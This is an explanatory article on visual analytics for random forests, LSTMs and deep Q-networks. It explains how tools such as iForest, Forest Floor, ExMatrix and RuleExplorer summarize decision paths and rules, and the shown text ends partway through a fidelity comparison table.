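# Visual analytics tools for random forests, recurrent networks and deep Q-networks

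## Random forests, recurrent networks, deep Q-networks and visual analytics

Visual analytics combines automated data analysis with interactive displays so that people can explore the results and reason about them. The term originally meant "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces", but *Model Literacy* (2026) notes that people increasingly use it for work that combines visualization with data mining and machine learning. One branch of the field studies machine learning models themselves. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, calls this interactive model analysis and groups the work by whether it aims to understand, diagnose or refine a model.

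Researchers have built visual analytics tools for many kinds of model. iForest displays random forests, LSTMVis and RNNVis display recurrent networks, and DQNViz displays deep Q-networks, which learn to choose actions, for example in video games. Anyone with a trained model of one of these kinds can print every number in it, but the numbers explain little. The reason differs for each kind of model, so it helps to know how each computes its output.

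### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting an input through a sequence of tests. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) gives an example with two features, X1 and X2, both between 0 and 1, and two classes, c1 and c2. The test at the root of the tree is X1 ≤ 0.7. An input that fails it goes to a leaf, an end point of the tree, with the label c2. An input that passes is then tested for X2 ≤ 0.5, and goes to another c2 leaf if it passes or to the only c1 leaf if it fails. The input (0.2, 0.7) passes the first test and fails the second, so the tree predicts c1. This sequence of tests is the input's decision path, which can be written as the rule "if X1 ≤ 0.7 and X2 > 0.5, then c1". The tree divides the square of possible inputs into three rectangles, each with one label.

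The training algorithm chooses the tests one at a time. At each node it looks for the split that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are among the training examples there. If $i(t)$ is the impurity of node $t$, and a split sends a share $p_L$ of the examples to the left and $p_R$ to the right, the reduction is

$$\Delta i = i(t) - p_L\, i(t_L) - p_R\, i(t_R).$$

The algorithm chooses the best split it can find at each node and doesn't revise earlier choices. It takes this shortcut because finding the smallest tree that best fits the training data is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

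Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, replaced the single decision tree with many trees, which differ because of two sources of randomness. First, each tree gets its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the original one, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. On average, about 37% of the original examples are missing from any one sample, according to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021). Second, at each node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features. Breiman tried subsets of a single feature and subsets of roughly $\log_2 M + 1$ features, where $M$ is the total number. He let every tree grow to full size without pruning (cutting branches back afterwards). The forest assigns an input to the class that gets the most votes from its trees. When the output is a number, the forest averages the trees' predictions.

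The gain in accuracy can be large. On a data set of letters with 26 classes, Breiman estimated the error of the individual trees at 19.8% and measured 3.5% for the forest. He also derived an upper bound on a forest's error,

$$PE^* \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2},$$

in which $s$, the strength, is the average margin by which the trees' vote for the right class exceeds their vote for the most popular wrong one, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. Breiman thought the bound was probably loose, but it does indicate what a good forest needs: trees that are accurate and that make different mistakes.

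Those differences also make a forest hard to read. A person can follow any one path in any one tree, but the forest for the letters had 100 trees. A full-grown tree needs at least one leaf for each of the 26 letters, so the forest has at least 2,600 paths. The true number must be far higher, since each leaf covers one box in a space of sixteen features, and one box will seldom contain every example of a letter. A single prediction uses 100 of these paths, one per tree, which test different features in different orders against different thresholds. Breiman wrote of the "black box" of the forest and proposed measures of variable importance as a start on opening it. These measures rank the features, but they do not show which ranges of values or combinations of features lead to a particular vote.

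### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A forest receives its whole input at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next. This vector is the hidden state, and each of its components is a hidden unit. The update is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, and $f$ is a function with the same learned weights at every step. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, use the example of a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Such a network multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. Word 3 can influence the prediction made after word 50 only if some trace of it survives the 47 updates in between.

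In simple recurrent networks such traces are difficult to learn, because the error signal used in training fades as it travels back through the steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced a design, the LSTM, that keeps this signal from decaying, and reported that it could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps in artificial tasks. An LSTM maintains a second vector beside the hidden state, the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory. Three gates regulate access to that memory. Each gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. A gate acts by multiplication, so a value of one lets everything through and a value of zero blocks it. With $\odot$ for component-by-component multiplication, the two central equations are

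$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content that could be added to the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. The function tanh maps each value to the range between −1 and 1.

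If one component of the cell state holds the value 0.8, it keeps that value as long as its forget gate stays at one and its input gate at zero. If the output gate is at zero during that time, the matching hidden unit is zero, even though the cell still stores 0.8. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), the purpose of the output gate is to let the cell keep information that is irrelevant to the current output but may matter later. A display of the hidden state alone can therefore miss information that the network has stored.

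The original LSTM had no forget gate; later researchers added one so that the network could clear its memory. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and music. In 5,400 runs, no variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical components.

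All of these quantities are easy to record but hard to interpret. An LSTM layer with 500 inputs and 500 hidden units has about two million weights, and processing a 1,000-word text produces 500,000 hidden-unit values and as many cell-state values. The units are unlabeled, and each unit's next value depends on gates that depend on every other unit, so its history cannot be interpreted on its own. Strobelt and colleagues attribute the difficulty to these millions of parameters and to the repeated transformation of large hidden states under conditions that change at every step.

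### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

Training a random forest or a language model involves comparing each prediction with a known answer, but reinforcement learning has no list of right answers. Instead, an agent takes actions in an environment, which returns a new state and a numerical reward. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues) lists four actions for the game (stay, fire the ball, move right, move left) and rewards of 1, 4 or 7 points, depending on which rows the ball hits. An episode is one game from start to finish. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, discounted so that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a number below one.

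The Q-value $Q(s, a)$ is the discounted future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If an agent knew the Q-values for the best possible play, written $Q^*$, it could play perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a') \,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over whatever chance there is in the environment. An action is worth what it earns now plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards.

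Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure. The algorithm starts from arbitrary estimates and, after each experience, moves $Q(s, a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. If the current estimate for moving left is 10, the move earns 4 points, the best estimate in the next state is 9, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, then the target is 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1, and the estimate moves up from 10 by some fraction of the difference. Only the 4 is observed. The other term comes from the algorithm's own estimate for the next state, and any error in that estimate spreads to the states that lead there. At the last step of an episode there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone.

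A table of Q-values works when there are few states, but a game screen can show far too many different images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network they called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes the four most recent frames, reduced to greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a Q-value for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's Q-value and the target.

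Combining a neural network with Q-learning could make the estimates diverge, so deep Q-networks include several additions to prevent this. The replay memory stores past experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and the network trains on random samples from it instead of the latest frames in order. Random sampling helps because successive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that currently favours moving left would otherwise train mostly on scenes from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew batches of 32. In the 2013 algorithm, the network being trained also computed its own targets, so the targets shifted with each adjustment. The 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, computes them with a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that is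 updated only periodically.

To explore, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. If it always took the highest-valued action, it would never test the alternatives that its early, poor estimates rank low. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then held it there. A recorded move is therefore not always the one with the highest Q-value.

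Mnih and colleagues trained networks on seven games. The networks beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. The training procedure was the same for every game, but each game needed its own network, and a network trained for one game could not play another well (*Learning to Play*, 2026). During training every positive reward counted as 1, whatever its size, so the Q-values displayed for these networks estimate discounted future scoring events, not points.

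Each of those networks trained on 10 million frames, and a single experience could be used in many updates. The score shows whether play improved, but not how. The network also contains no explicit statement of a strategy. A high Q-value for moving left predicts high future reward from that move without explaining why. Wang and colleagues describe the training as long and blind. They wanted to find out which strategies an agent had learned, when it learned them, and which part of the network was responsible.

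### Linked views, single predictions and projections

A visual analytics system summarizes large quantities of numbers and lets the user move between the summaries and the detail. Each display is called a view, and views are linked when a selection in one updates the others. da Silva, Cook and Lee (2017) built a small system of this type for forests, described in *Interactive Graphics for Visually Diagnosing Forest Classifiers in R*. One plot shows the measurements of every case in the data, another shows how the trees' votes for each case divide among the classes, and a third shows which cases the forest treats as similar. When the user selects some points, the program marks those cases in a shared data table and highlights them in every plot. A user who selects the cases with divided votes can then see whether their measurements have anything in common.

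The same system has one tab for individual cases and another for the trees of the forest. Explaining one prediction and describing a whole model are different tasks. An explanation of one prediction can be exact without applying to other inputs. In the two-split tree above, the rule "X1 ≤ 0.7 and X2 > 0.5" fully explains the prediction on (0.2, 0.7) but gives no information about inputs with X1 above 0.7. A description of a large model usually has to leave things out, so it may be wrong about a particular input. With a recurrent network, a user might want to know why the model predicted a certain word at a certain place, or what a hidden unit responds to across a large body of text. With a game-playing agent, a user might want to understand one move or a habit of play.

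Many of these systems also rely on projection, which draws vectors with many components as points on a flat surface. da Silva and colleagues used a data set of 200 crabs from two species, with five body measurements each. For every pair of crabs, they calculated the share of trees in which both ended up in the same leaf. They then applied multidimensional scaling, which places points so that distances in the drawing approximate the dissimilarities in the data. The two species were clearly separated, while males and females overlapped more. Another common method, t-SNE, focuses on keeping near neighbours close together. No flat drawing can preserve every distance among vectors with hundreds of components, so a cluster on the screen may not correspond to a group in the data.

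## How iForest displays the decision paths behind a prediction

*iForest* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents a visual analytics system for inspecting the votes behind a random forest's predictions. According to the paper, to understand a prediction, a user would have to compare all the decision paths behind it in the context of all the trees. No one can do this by reading, so the system summarizes the paths.

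iForest has three views. The data overview helps the user find a case to examine, the decision path view breaks down the forest's prediction for that case, and the feature view describes how each feature relates to the predictions in general.

### Finding a case to examine

The data overview contains a confusion matrix, a table of predicted classes against actual ones. iForest handles two classes, positive and negative, so the matrix has four cells. If the forest predicts which Titanic passengers survived, and survival is the positive class, a false negative is a survivor whom the forest classified as dead.

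A t-SNE projection beside the matrix shows each data item as a circle, and the user can pan and zoom the view. Zhao and colleagues intended it for case-based reasoning, in which a person judges a prediction by comparing the case with similar ones.

The projection is less useful for finding doubtful predictions. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) discusses iForest's projection of the Titanic data, in which one group of passengers did not stand apart even though the forest had low confidence that they belonged to the same class as their neighbours. Elsewhere, cases with different classes and confidence levels lay side by side. One likely reason is that t-SNE places items by overall similarity, while a tree can separate two nearly identical passengers with a single threshold. A user who looks only for isolated circles will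 miss such cases.

### The paths of one input

The decision path view begins with another projection, in which each circle represents the path that the chosen case took through one tree. The display also shows the ratio of positive to negative paths. The user can lasso some of the circles to study those paths separately, for example those from a cluster of trees that voted against the majority.

The feature summary then describes the selected paths one feature at a time. Each feature has a cell with a bar chart of the ranges that the paths allow and a vertical bar at the case's own value. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with two paths:

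- Path I tests A at the root and C in the next two layers. Its conditions are A < 0.5 and 1.5 < C < 3.5.
- Path II tests C at the root and then A. Its conditions are C > 2.5 and A < 0.5.

The thresholds cut the range of C into four intervals, and the summary depends on how many paths cover each one.

| Value of C | Path I | Path II | Paths covering the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | no | no | 0 |
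| 1.5 to 2.5 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | yes | yes | 2 |
| above 3.5 | no | yes | 1 |

For A, both paths cover everything below 0.5 and neither covers anything above it.

The case followed every path on display, so its value must lie where the count is highest. If that value is C = 3, lowering C to 2 would rule out path II, and raising it to 4 would rule out path I. The tree containing the excluded path would then send the case down a different one, which might still end in the same class. A drop in the count therefore marks a value at which a tree's vote could change.

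As long as each feature stays within its interval with the highest count, in this case A below 0.5 and C between 2.5 and 3.5, both paths apply and both votes stay the same. If the user selects all the paths of a forest, these intervals form a box around the case within which the forest's prediction cannot change. The feature summary is enough to determine this box, which is just one interval per feature. But every tree adds its own thresholds, so the box can be very narrow in a large forest. Most questions about a prediction concern larger changes, for which the summary can be ambiguous.

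Feature summaries do not record which conditions belong to the same path, so they cannot show how many trees' votes could change when a case's values change. Suppose a case has A = 0.2, B = 0.5 and C = 3, and two forests have two trees each. In forest P, the case follows the paths "A < 0.5 and C > 2.5" and "B < 1". In forest Q, it follows "A < 0.5 and B < 1" and "C > 2.5". The feature summaries are identical because both forests have the same condition on each feature. If A rises to 0.8 and C falls to 2, the case leaves only one of its paths in forest P, so one vote could change, but it leaves both paths in forest Q, so two votes could change.

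### What the flow display adds

The decision path flow, the third part of the decision path view, shows the feature ranges layer by layer, from the root to the leaves. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) describes iForest's display as similar to a Sankey diagram, in which bands of varying width connect successive stages.

This kind of display can distinguish forests P and Q. Suppose the longer path in P tests C and then A, while the longer path in Q tests B and then A. Both forests have one test of B and one of C in the root layer and one test of A in the second layer, so the layers alone look the same. But a band connects C to A in forest P and B to A in forest Q.

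The ambiguity can return with longer paths. For example, one forest might have paths that test features A → B → C and D → B → E, while another has paths that test A → B → E and D → B → C. If the display merges paths that test the same feature in the same layer, as Sankey diagrams do, both forests have bands from A and D into B and from B to C and E, so users cannot tell which incoming band continues into which outgoing one. They can avoid this by selecting a single path with the lasso, because all of its conditions belong together. That works for a few paths, but the summary was meant to save users from checking a hundred paths one by one. Later systems keep the conditions together by giving each rule its own row in a matrix.

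An earlier paper, *A network flow approach to visualising the roles of covariates* (2017), drew every path as its own line in a parallel coordinates plot, which has a row of vertical axes. Each axis stands for one position on the path, starting with the root node, and a line crosses the axis at the feature that the path tests there. The paper applied this to a forest of 500 trees for classifying ground cover and plotted the first five nodes of every path. The plot covers the whole forest, whereas iForest's flow covers the paths of one case. It has a similar weakness because when two lines cross an axis at the same point, the reader cannot tell which is which on the other side.

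Layers also introduce differences that don't affect the predictions. A path that tests A < 0.5 and then C > 2.5 accepts the same inputs as one that runs those tests in the opposite order, but the two look different in a layered drawing. Sondag and colleagues give an example of two whole trees that differ in the order of their splits but contain the same rules. The order has some meaning, but because each node considers a random draw of features, a feature may be at the root of a tree only because stronger features were not drawn.

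### The feature view and partial dependence

Both of these summaries explain a single prediction, while the feature view describes the whole forest. It has a cell for each feature, which shows the feature's importance, the distribution of its values in the data, the distribution of the thresholds where the trees split on it, and a partial dependence plot.

A partial dependence plot shows how the forest's average prediction changes with one feature. To compute it for feature $j$ at the value $v$, the program sets feature $j$ to $v$ in every example in the data, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

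$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, x_{i,-j}).$$

Here $f$ is the forest's predicted probability of the positive class, $N$ is the number of examples, and $x_{i,-j}$ holds the values of example $i$ on all features except $j$. If the curve is high at 60, the forest gives the positive class a high probability on average when feature $j$ is set to 60 in every example.

A simpler method fixes all the other features at their means and varies only the one of interest. In *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests*, Welling, Refsgaard and colleagues (2016) plot a model of two features as a surface with a hill, and the slice through the means misses the hill almost completely. Partial dependence takes a separate slice through each data point, so some slices cross the hill. It then averages the slices, which can hide interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the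 value of another.

The exclusive-or is an extreme example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be binary features, and let the class be positive when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose also that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the data. Neither feature reduces impurity at the root on its own, but small chance imbalances in each tree's training sample lead the algorithm to split on one of them anyway, and a split on the other then separates the classes perfectly. A forest can therefore learn the pattern and predict a probability of 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The partial dependence on $x_1$ is then

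$$\mathrm{PD}_1(0) = \tfrac12 f(0,0) + \tfrac12 f(0,1) = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{PD}_1(1) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(1,1) = \tfrac12.$$

The plot is flat, and by symmetry the plot for $x_2$ is too. Together the two features determine the class completely, but each appears to have no effect in its own plot.

If the data are unbalanced, the plot is no longer flat but can still mislead. If $x_2 = 1$ in 70% of the examples, the partial dependence on $x_1$ falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A reader would conclude that $x_1$ lowers the chance of a positive prediction, but it raises that chance for the other 30% of the examples.

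Other parts of iForest give some protection against this error. A flat curve for a feature on which the trees often split suggests an interaction, but only weakly, because fully grown trees also split on features unrelated to the outcome. The decision path view is more informative. For the input (1, 0), the summary would show that the paths depend on both features, but the user would have to open several cases and compare them to discover the exclusive-or.

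Partial dependence has another problem when features are correlated. Suppose the features include a person's age and years of work experience. To compute the curve for experience at 30 years, the program assigns 30 years of experience to everyone, including the 20-year-olds. The average then includes the forest's predictions for these impossible people. Welling and colleagues warn that a model's predictions far from its training data may not reflect any real pattern. iForest plots each feature's distribution beside the curve, so a user can see that few people have 30 years of experience, but not that none of them are 20.

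### How Forest Floor avoids the averaging

One remedy is an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws each slice as its own line instead of averaging them. In the exclusive-or example, half the lines would rise and half would fall. These plots still rely on artificial combinations of values, and the effects of other features shift the lines up or down. Welling and colleagues instead proposed Forest Floor, which uses the structure of the trees.

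It starts from the fact that every node of a tree has a prediction, not just the leaves. For a numerical outcome, a node's prediction is the average outcome of the training examples that reached it, and for a class it is the share of those examples that belong to the class. As an input moves down its path, the prediction changes at every step. Forest Floor credits each change to the feature that the tree tested at that step. The total for one feature, averaged over the trees, is its feature contribution $F_{il}$, where $i$ is the input and $l$ the feature. The contributions add up to the prediction:

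$$\hat y_i = \bar y + \sum_{l} F_{il},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data. The sum includes a correction for the random resampling, which is normally negligible.

In the exclusive-or example, the prediction at the root is 0.5. For the input (1, 0), a tree that tests $x_1$ first still predicts 0.5 after that test, because half of the training examples with $x_1 = 1$ are positive, so $x_1$ contributes 0. The test of $x_2$ then raises the prediction to 1, so $x_2$ contributes 0.5. In a tree that tests $x_2$ first, $x_1$ contributes the 0.5 instead. If half of the trees use each order, each feature contributes 0.25 on average, and adding these contributions to the root prediction gives the forest's prediction, 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. For the input (1, 1), both contributions are −0.25.

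Forest Floor plots one point per training example, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. At both $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, there are points at 0.25 and −0.25. These average to zero, so partial dependence shows no effect, but Forest Floor shows the spread. Colouring the points by $x_2$ explains this spread, since the upper points all have $x_2 = 0$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$ at $x_1 = 0$. Because each point is a real example, the plot also avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

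As a refinement, Welling and colleagues calculate each training example's feature contributions using only the trees whose samples left it out, so that trees fitted to that example do not distort the result. They also measure how much of a feature's contribution a plot explains, using the squared correlation between the actual contributions and estimates based only on the features shown. Each example is left out of its own estimate. A value near 1 means that the plot explains nearly all of the contribution, while a low value indicates an interaction with a feature not shown, or noise.

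They tested the method on 5,000 simulated examples with the formula

$$y = x_1^2 + \tfrac12 \sin(2\pi x_2) + x_3 x_4 + \text{noise}.$$

All features ranged from −1 to 1, and two other features had no influence on $y$. The product $x_3 x_4$ behaves like an exclusive-or, because raising $x_3$ increases $y$ when $x_4$ is positive and decreases it when $x_4$ is negative. Plots of single features explained more than 95% of the variance in the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but less than 10% for $x_3$ and $x_4$. When the researchers coloured the points by $x_3$, the colours formed a vertical gradient in the plot for $x_4$, which suggested that the two features interact. A three-dimensional plot of both features explained about 90%.

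The method also revealed an interaction in real data. Welling and colleagues trained a forest to predict a tasting panel's ratings of about 4,900 white wines from 11 chemical measurements. A plot of volatile acidity alone explained 69% of the variance in that variable's contributions to the predicted rating, and adding alcohol content raised this to about 94%. Volatile acidity lowered the predicted rating in wines with less than 10% alcohol and raised it slightly in stronger wines. The forest explained only 56% of the variance in the actual ratings, so the plots show how the model behaves but give only tentative evidence about wine itself.

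Feature contributions depend on how the trees grew as well as on what they predict. If every tree in the exclusive-or forest tested $x_1$ first, all the credit would go to $x_2$, even though the predictions would be the same. Forest Floor also leaves much of the search to the user. With 11 features there are 55 possible pairs, and an interaction among three features may not fit in any of these plots. The colours and the explained variance help the user decide where to look. Forest Floor is an R package, and RDocumentation's *forestFloor* (2017) lists a version from May 2017 as the latest.

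Welling and colleagues thought displays based on rules or trees were suitable for teaching how a forest can model data, but not for interpreting a particular forest, because hundreds or thousands of rules may remain even after simplification, and it is unclear which of them matter and which cancel out. iForest's decision path view avoids part of this objection by showing only the paths that one case took, each of which is exactly one vote. The objection still applies to descriptions of the whole model.

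### The Titanic and German Credit scenarios

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated iForest in two usage scenarios and ran a small user study. One scenario used the Titanic data, with 891 passengers and six features after preprocessing. The other used the German Credit data, with 1,000 bank accounts and nine features.

The low-confidence passengers described above come from the Titanic scenario. Both data sets are easy to display because their six or nine feature cells fit on one screen. With several hundred features, the user would have to choose which cells to look at, probably by importance.

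Both scenarios have two classes, and Zhao and colleagues listed support for more classes and for numerical outcomes as future work. The restriction affects most of the design. With two classes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so iForest needs only one partial dependence curve per feature and one ratio of positive to negative paths. Breiman's letter data has 26 classes, so each feature would need 26 curves, and the colours in the projections would be hard to tell apart. With a numerical outcome, every path ends in a number, so there are no positive or negative paths to count.

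Forest Floor can handle three classes, but the plots are harder to read. Welling and colleagues applied it to a survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia. Their forest predicted whether each woman used no contraception, a long-term method or a short-term one, and the plots show every woman three times, once per class in a different colour. The number of children had the largest effect, shifting predicted probabilities by up to 0.30, and women with no children or one child were more likely to be classed as using no contraception. The forest was wrong for 44% of the women, compared with 57% for always guessing the most common answer.

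Zhao and colleagues also hoped to support boosted trees and to help users diagnose and debug a forest. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the combined output of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Paths in a boosted model contribute different amounts, so the number of paths covering an interval would no longer be a count of equal votes. The display would have to weight each path by the size of its contribution.

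## Displaying a forest as rules or as groups of similar trees

iForest explains one prediction at a time. According to *Forest-ORE* (2024), such explanations are useful where decisions have legal or moral constraints, but they generally give no overview of the forest. An overview has to deal with all the paths at once, and there are often thousands of them. Some systems list the paths as rules and pick out the ones worth reading, while others group similar paths or trees.

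### One row per rule in ExMatrix

ExMatrix, which Popolin Neto and Paulovich introduced in 2020, shows a random forest as a matrix with a row for each rule, a column for each feature and conditions in the cells. *Random Forest interpretability* (Popolin Neto, 2022) describes how the program builds a row. A path can test the same feature several times, so the program merges those tests into one interval. The lower limit is the highest threshold that the feature must exceed, and the upper limit is the lowest threshold that it must not exceed. If the path sets only one limit, the other is the feature's smallest or largest value in the data. If the path never tests the feature, the cell stays blank.

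For example, in a forest that classifies iris flowers into three species using four measurements, one rule predicts versicolor if the sepal length is between 6.15 and 7.9 and the petal width is between 0.75 and 1.75. The rule's row has bars in the cells for those two measurements, and the other two cells are blank. The colour of a bar shows the predicted class, and its position and width show the interval. Next to the row, one column shows the rule's coverage, the share of the class's training examples that meet its conditions (10 of 35 versicolor flowers). Another shows its certainty, the mix of classes in the leaf (83% versicolor and 17% virginica).

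Each row keeps a path's conditions together, so the matrix can distinguish the forests P and Q above, which had identical feature summaries in iForest. The matrix ignores the order of the tests, so two paths with the same conditions look the same. It also works for more than two classes, since each class only needs its own colour.

### When there are too many rows

Popolin Neto demonstrated ExMatrix on a forest of 128 trees that classified breast cell samples as benign or malignant from 30 features. The forest had 3,278 rules and misclassified only one test sample. When he sorted the rules by coverage and the features by importance, the top rows showed that low feature values went with benign predictions and high values with malignant ones. This pattern became clearer after he filtered out low-coverage rules.

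Every rule needs at least one line of pixels. A 4K screen has 2,160 lines, too few for this forest, and bars become hard to compare long before they are one pixel high. Doubling the number of trees roughly doubles the number of rows. Sondag and colleagues also criticize ExMatrix because its rows quickly become too small. Filtering by coverage solves the space problem, but the removed rules still affect the forest's predictions. A tree's vote has the same weight whether an input reaches a leaf with a hundred training examples or with one. The filtered matrix therefore shows how the forest treats typical inputs and can leave out the rules that decide unusual ones.

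For a single prediction, ExMatrix needs only one row per tree, so the limit seldom matters. An extra column shows the cumulative vote, which is the average of the class probabilities over the rows down to that point. The last cell gives the forest's final result, and a black line marks the row after which the remaining trees no longer change the decision. The misclassified breast sample was malignant, but its final result was 55% benign.

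Another version of the matrix shows what would have to change for each tree to vote differently. For each rule in the tree that predicts another class, the program measures how far the input lies outside the rule's interval on each feature, divides this by the feature's range and adds up the results. It displays the rule with the smallest total. Popolin Neto describes a hypothetical bank manager who uses this view on a loan application that the forest rejected with a probability of 65%. She finds that reducing the loan from $1,207 to $867 and the number of payments from 24 to 15 turns the rejection into an approval. The view suggests which features to change, but it treats each tree separately. A change that switches one tree's vote as intended may switch other votes in the opposite direction, so the user has to run the new values through the forest to know the result.

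### How RuleExplorer chooses which rules to show

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep the matrix in *RuleExplorer* but show about 80 rules at a time. They select both common and unusual rules because, they argue, selecting only common ones hides the unusual ones, which often expose flaws in a model. For example, a forest might approve credit card applications from people with a driver's licence because applicants with a licence in the training data also had good incomes.

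The program first encodes each rule as a vector. For a numerical feature, the vector contains the two ends of the rule's interval, rescaled so that the feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a categorical feature, it contains one number per category, which is the category's share of the data if the rule accepts it and 0 if not. If three categories have 10, 20 and 30 examples and the rule accepts the first two, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 0.

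The program then fits a logistic regression, a simple model that calculates class probabilities from weighted sums of its inputs, to predict the class of each rule from its vector. If $p_j$ is the probability that the regression gives to the class that rule $j$ actually predicts, the rule's anomaly score is

$$s_j = 1 - p_j.$$

Suppose most rules that require a low income and a past default lead to rejection. The regression might then estimate a 0.1 probability of approval under these conditions, so a rule that approves such applicants would have an anomaly score of 0.9.

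A high score means only that a weighted sum fails to predict the rule's class, so the rule may still be correct. The score can also be uninformative, as in the exclusive-or example above. A tree there needs four rules, one for each combination of values, and no weighted sum can separate the two positive rules from the two negative ones. The regression would give each rule a probability of 0.5, so all four would have the same anomaly score.

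Next, the program selects the rules to display. Let $z_j$ be 1 if it selects rule $j$ and 0 if not. Apart from possible scaling factors, the selection solves

$$\min_{z}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(\hat y_i, \ell_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j z_j \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \le M, \quad z_j \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the class that the full set of rules predicts for example $i$, and $\hat y_{i,c}$ is the score that the selected rules give to class $c$. The first sum penalizes selections that do not reproduce the model's predictions, and the second rewards anomalous rules. The loss for one example is

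$$\mathcal{L}(\hat y_i, \ell_i) = \max\left(\xi - \left(\hat y_{i,\ell_i} - \max_{c \ne \ell_i} \hat y_{i,c}\right),\, 0\right).$$

The loss is zero if the model's class leads every other class by at least the margin $\xi$. If the margin is 0.5 and the selected rules give 0.7 to the model's class and 0.4 to the runner-up, the lead is 0.3 and the loss is 0.2. The formula does not use the true labels, so rules are selected to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which suits a user who is looking for the mistakes.

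Li and colleagues set $M$ to 80, based on the screen size and the preferences of the bankers and traders they consulted. They first choose the $\xi$ that gives the highest fidelity with $\lambda$ at zero, then adjust $\lambda$ to bring in more anomalous rules without lowering fidelity by more than 1%. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so the program allows fractional values of $z_j$, solves this easier problem and rounds the results. This took about a minute for a model with 7,085 rules and three to four hours for one with 81,000.

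The program assigns each hidden rule to the most similar rule on the screen, using a distance between their vectors that gives more weight to frequently used features. When the user selects some rows and zooms in, the program repeats its selection process on those rules and the hidden ones assigned to them. This time it tries to match the model's predictions only on the examples that these rules cover. The selected rows stay in view, with the new rules indented below them. A user can reach any rule this way, but only by opening the right rows. Seeing all 81,000 rules at 80 per screen would take more than a thousand screens.

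### How much 80 rules preserve

Li and colleagues compared their selection with three other methods, each limited to 80 rules. RuleMatrix and HSR generate new rules that imitate the model, while node harvest selects the model's own rules but can handle only two classes. The researchers trained a random forest and a boosted model on each of six public data sets, holding back a quarter of the data for testing. They measured fidelity as the share of test examples on which the 80 rules and the full model gave the same prediction. The results for the random forests were as follows:

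| Data set | Rules in the forest | RuleExplorer | RuleMatrix | HSR | Node harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 7,085 | 95.4% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Wine quality | 28,116 | 87.3% | 86.7% | 74.8% | 51.8% |
| Crime | 12,576 | 91.8% | 90.4% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| Abalone | 23,500 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 67.0% | – |
| Obesity | 19,490 | 85.6% | 77.2% | 72.8% | – |
| Dry bean | 6,209 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 87.3% | – |

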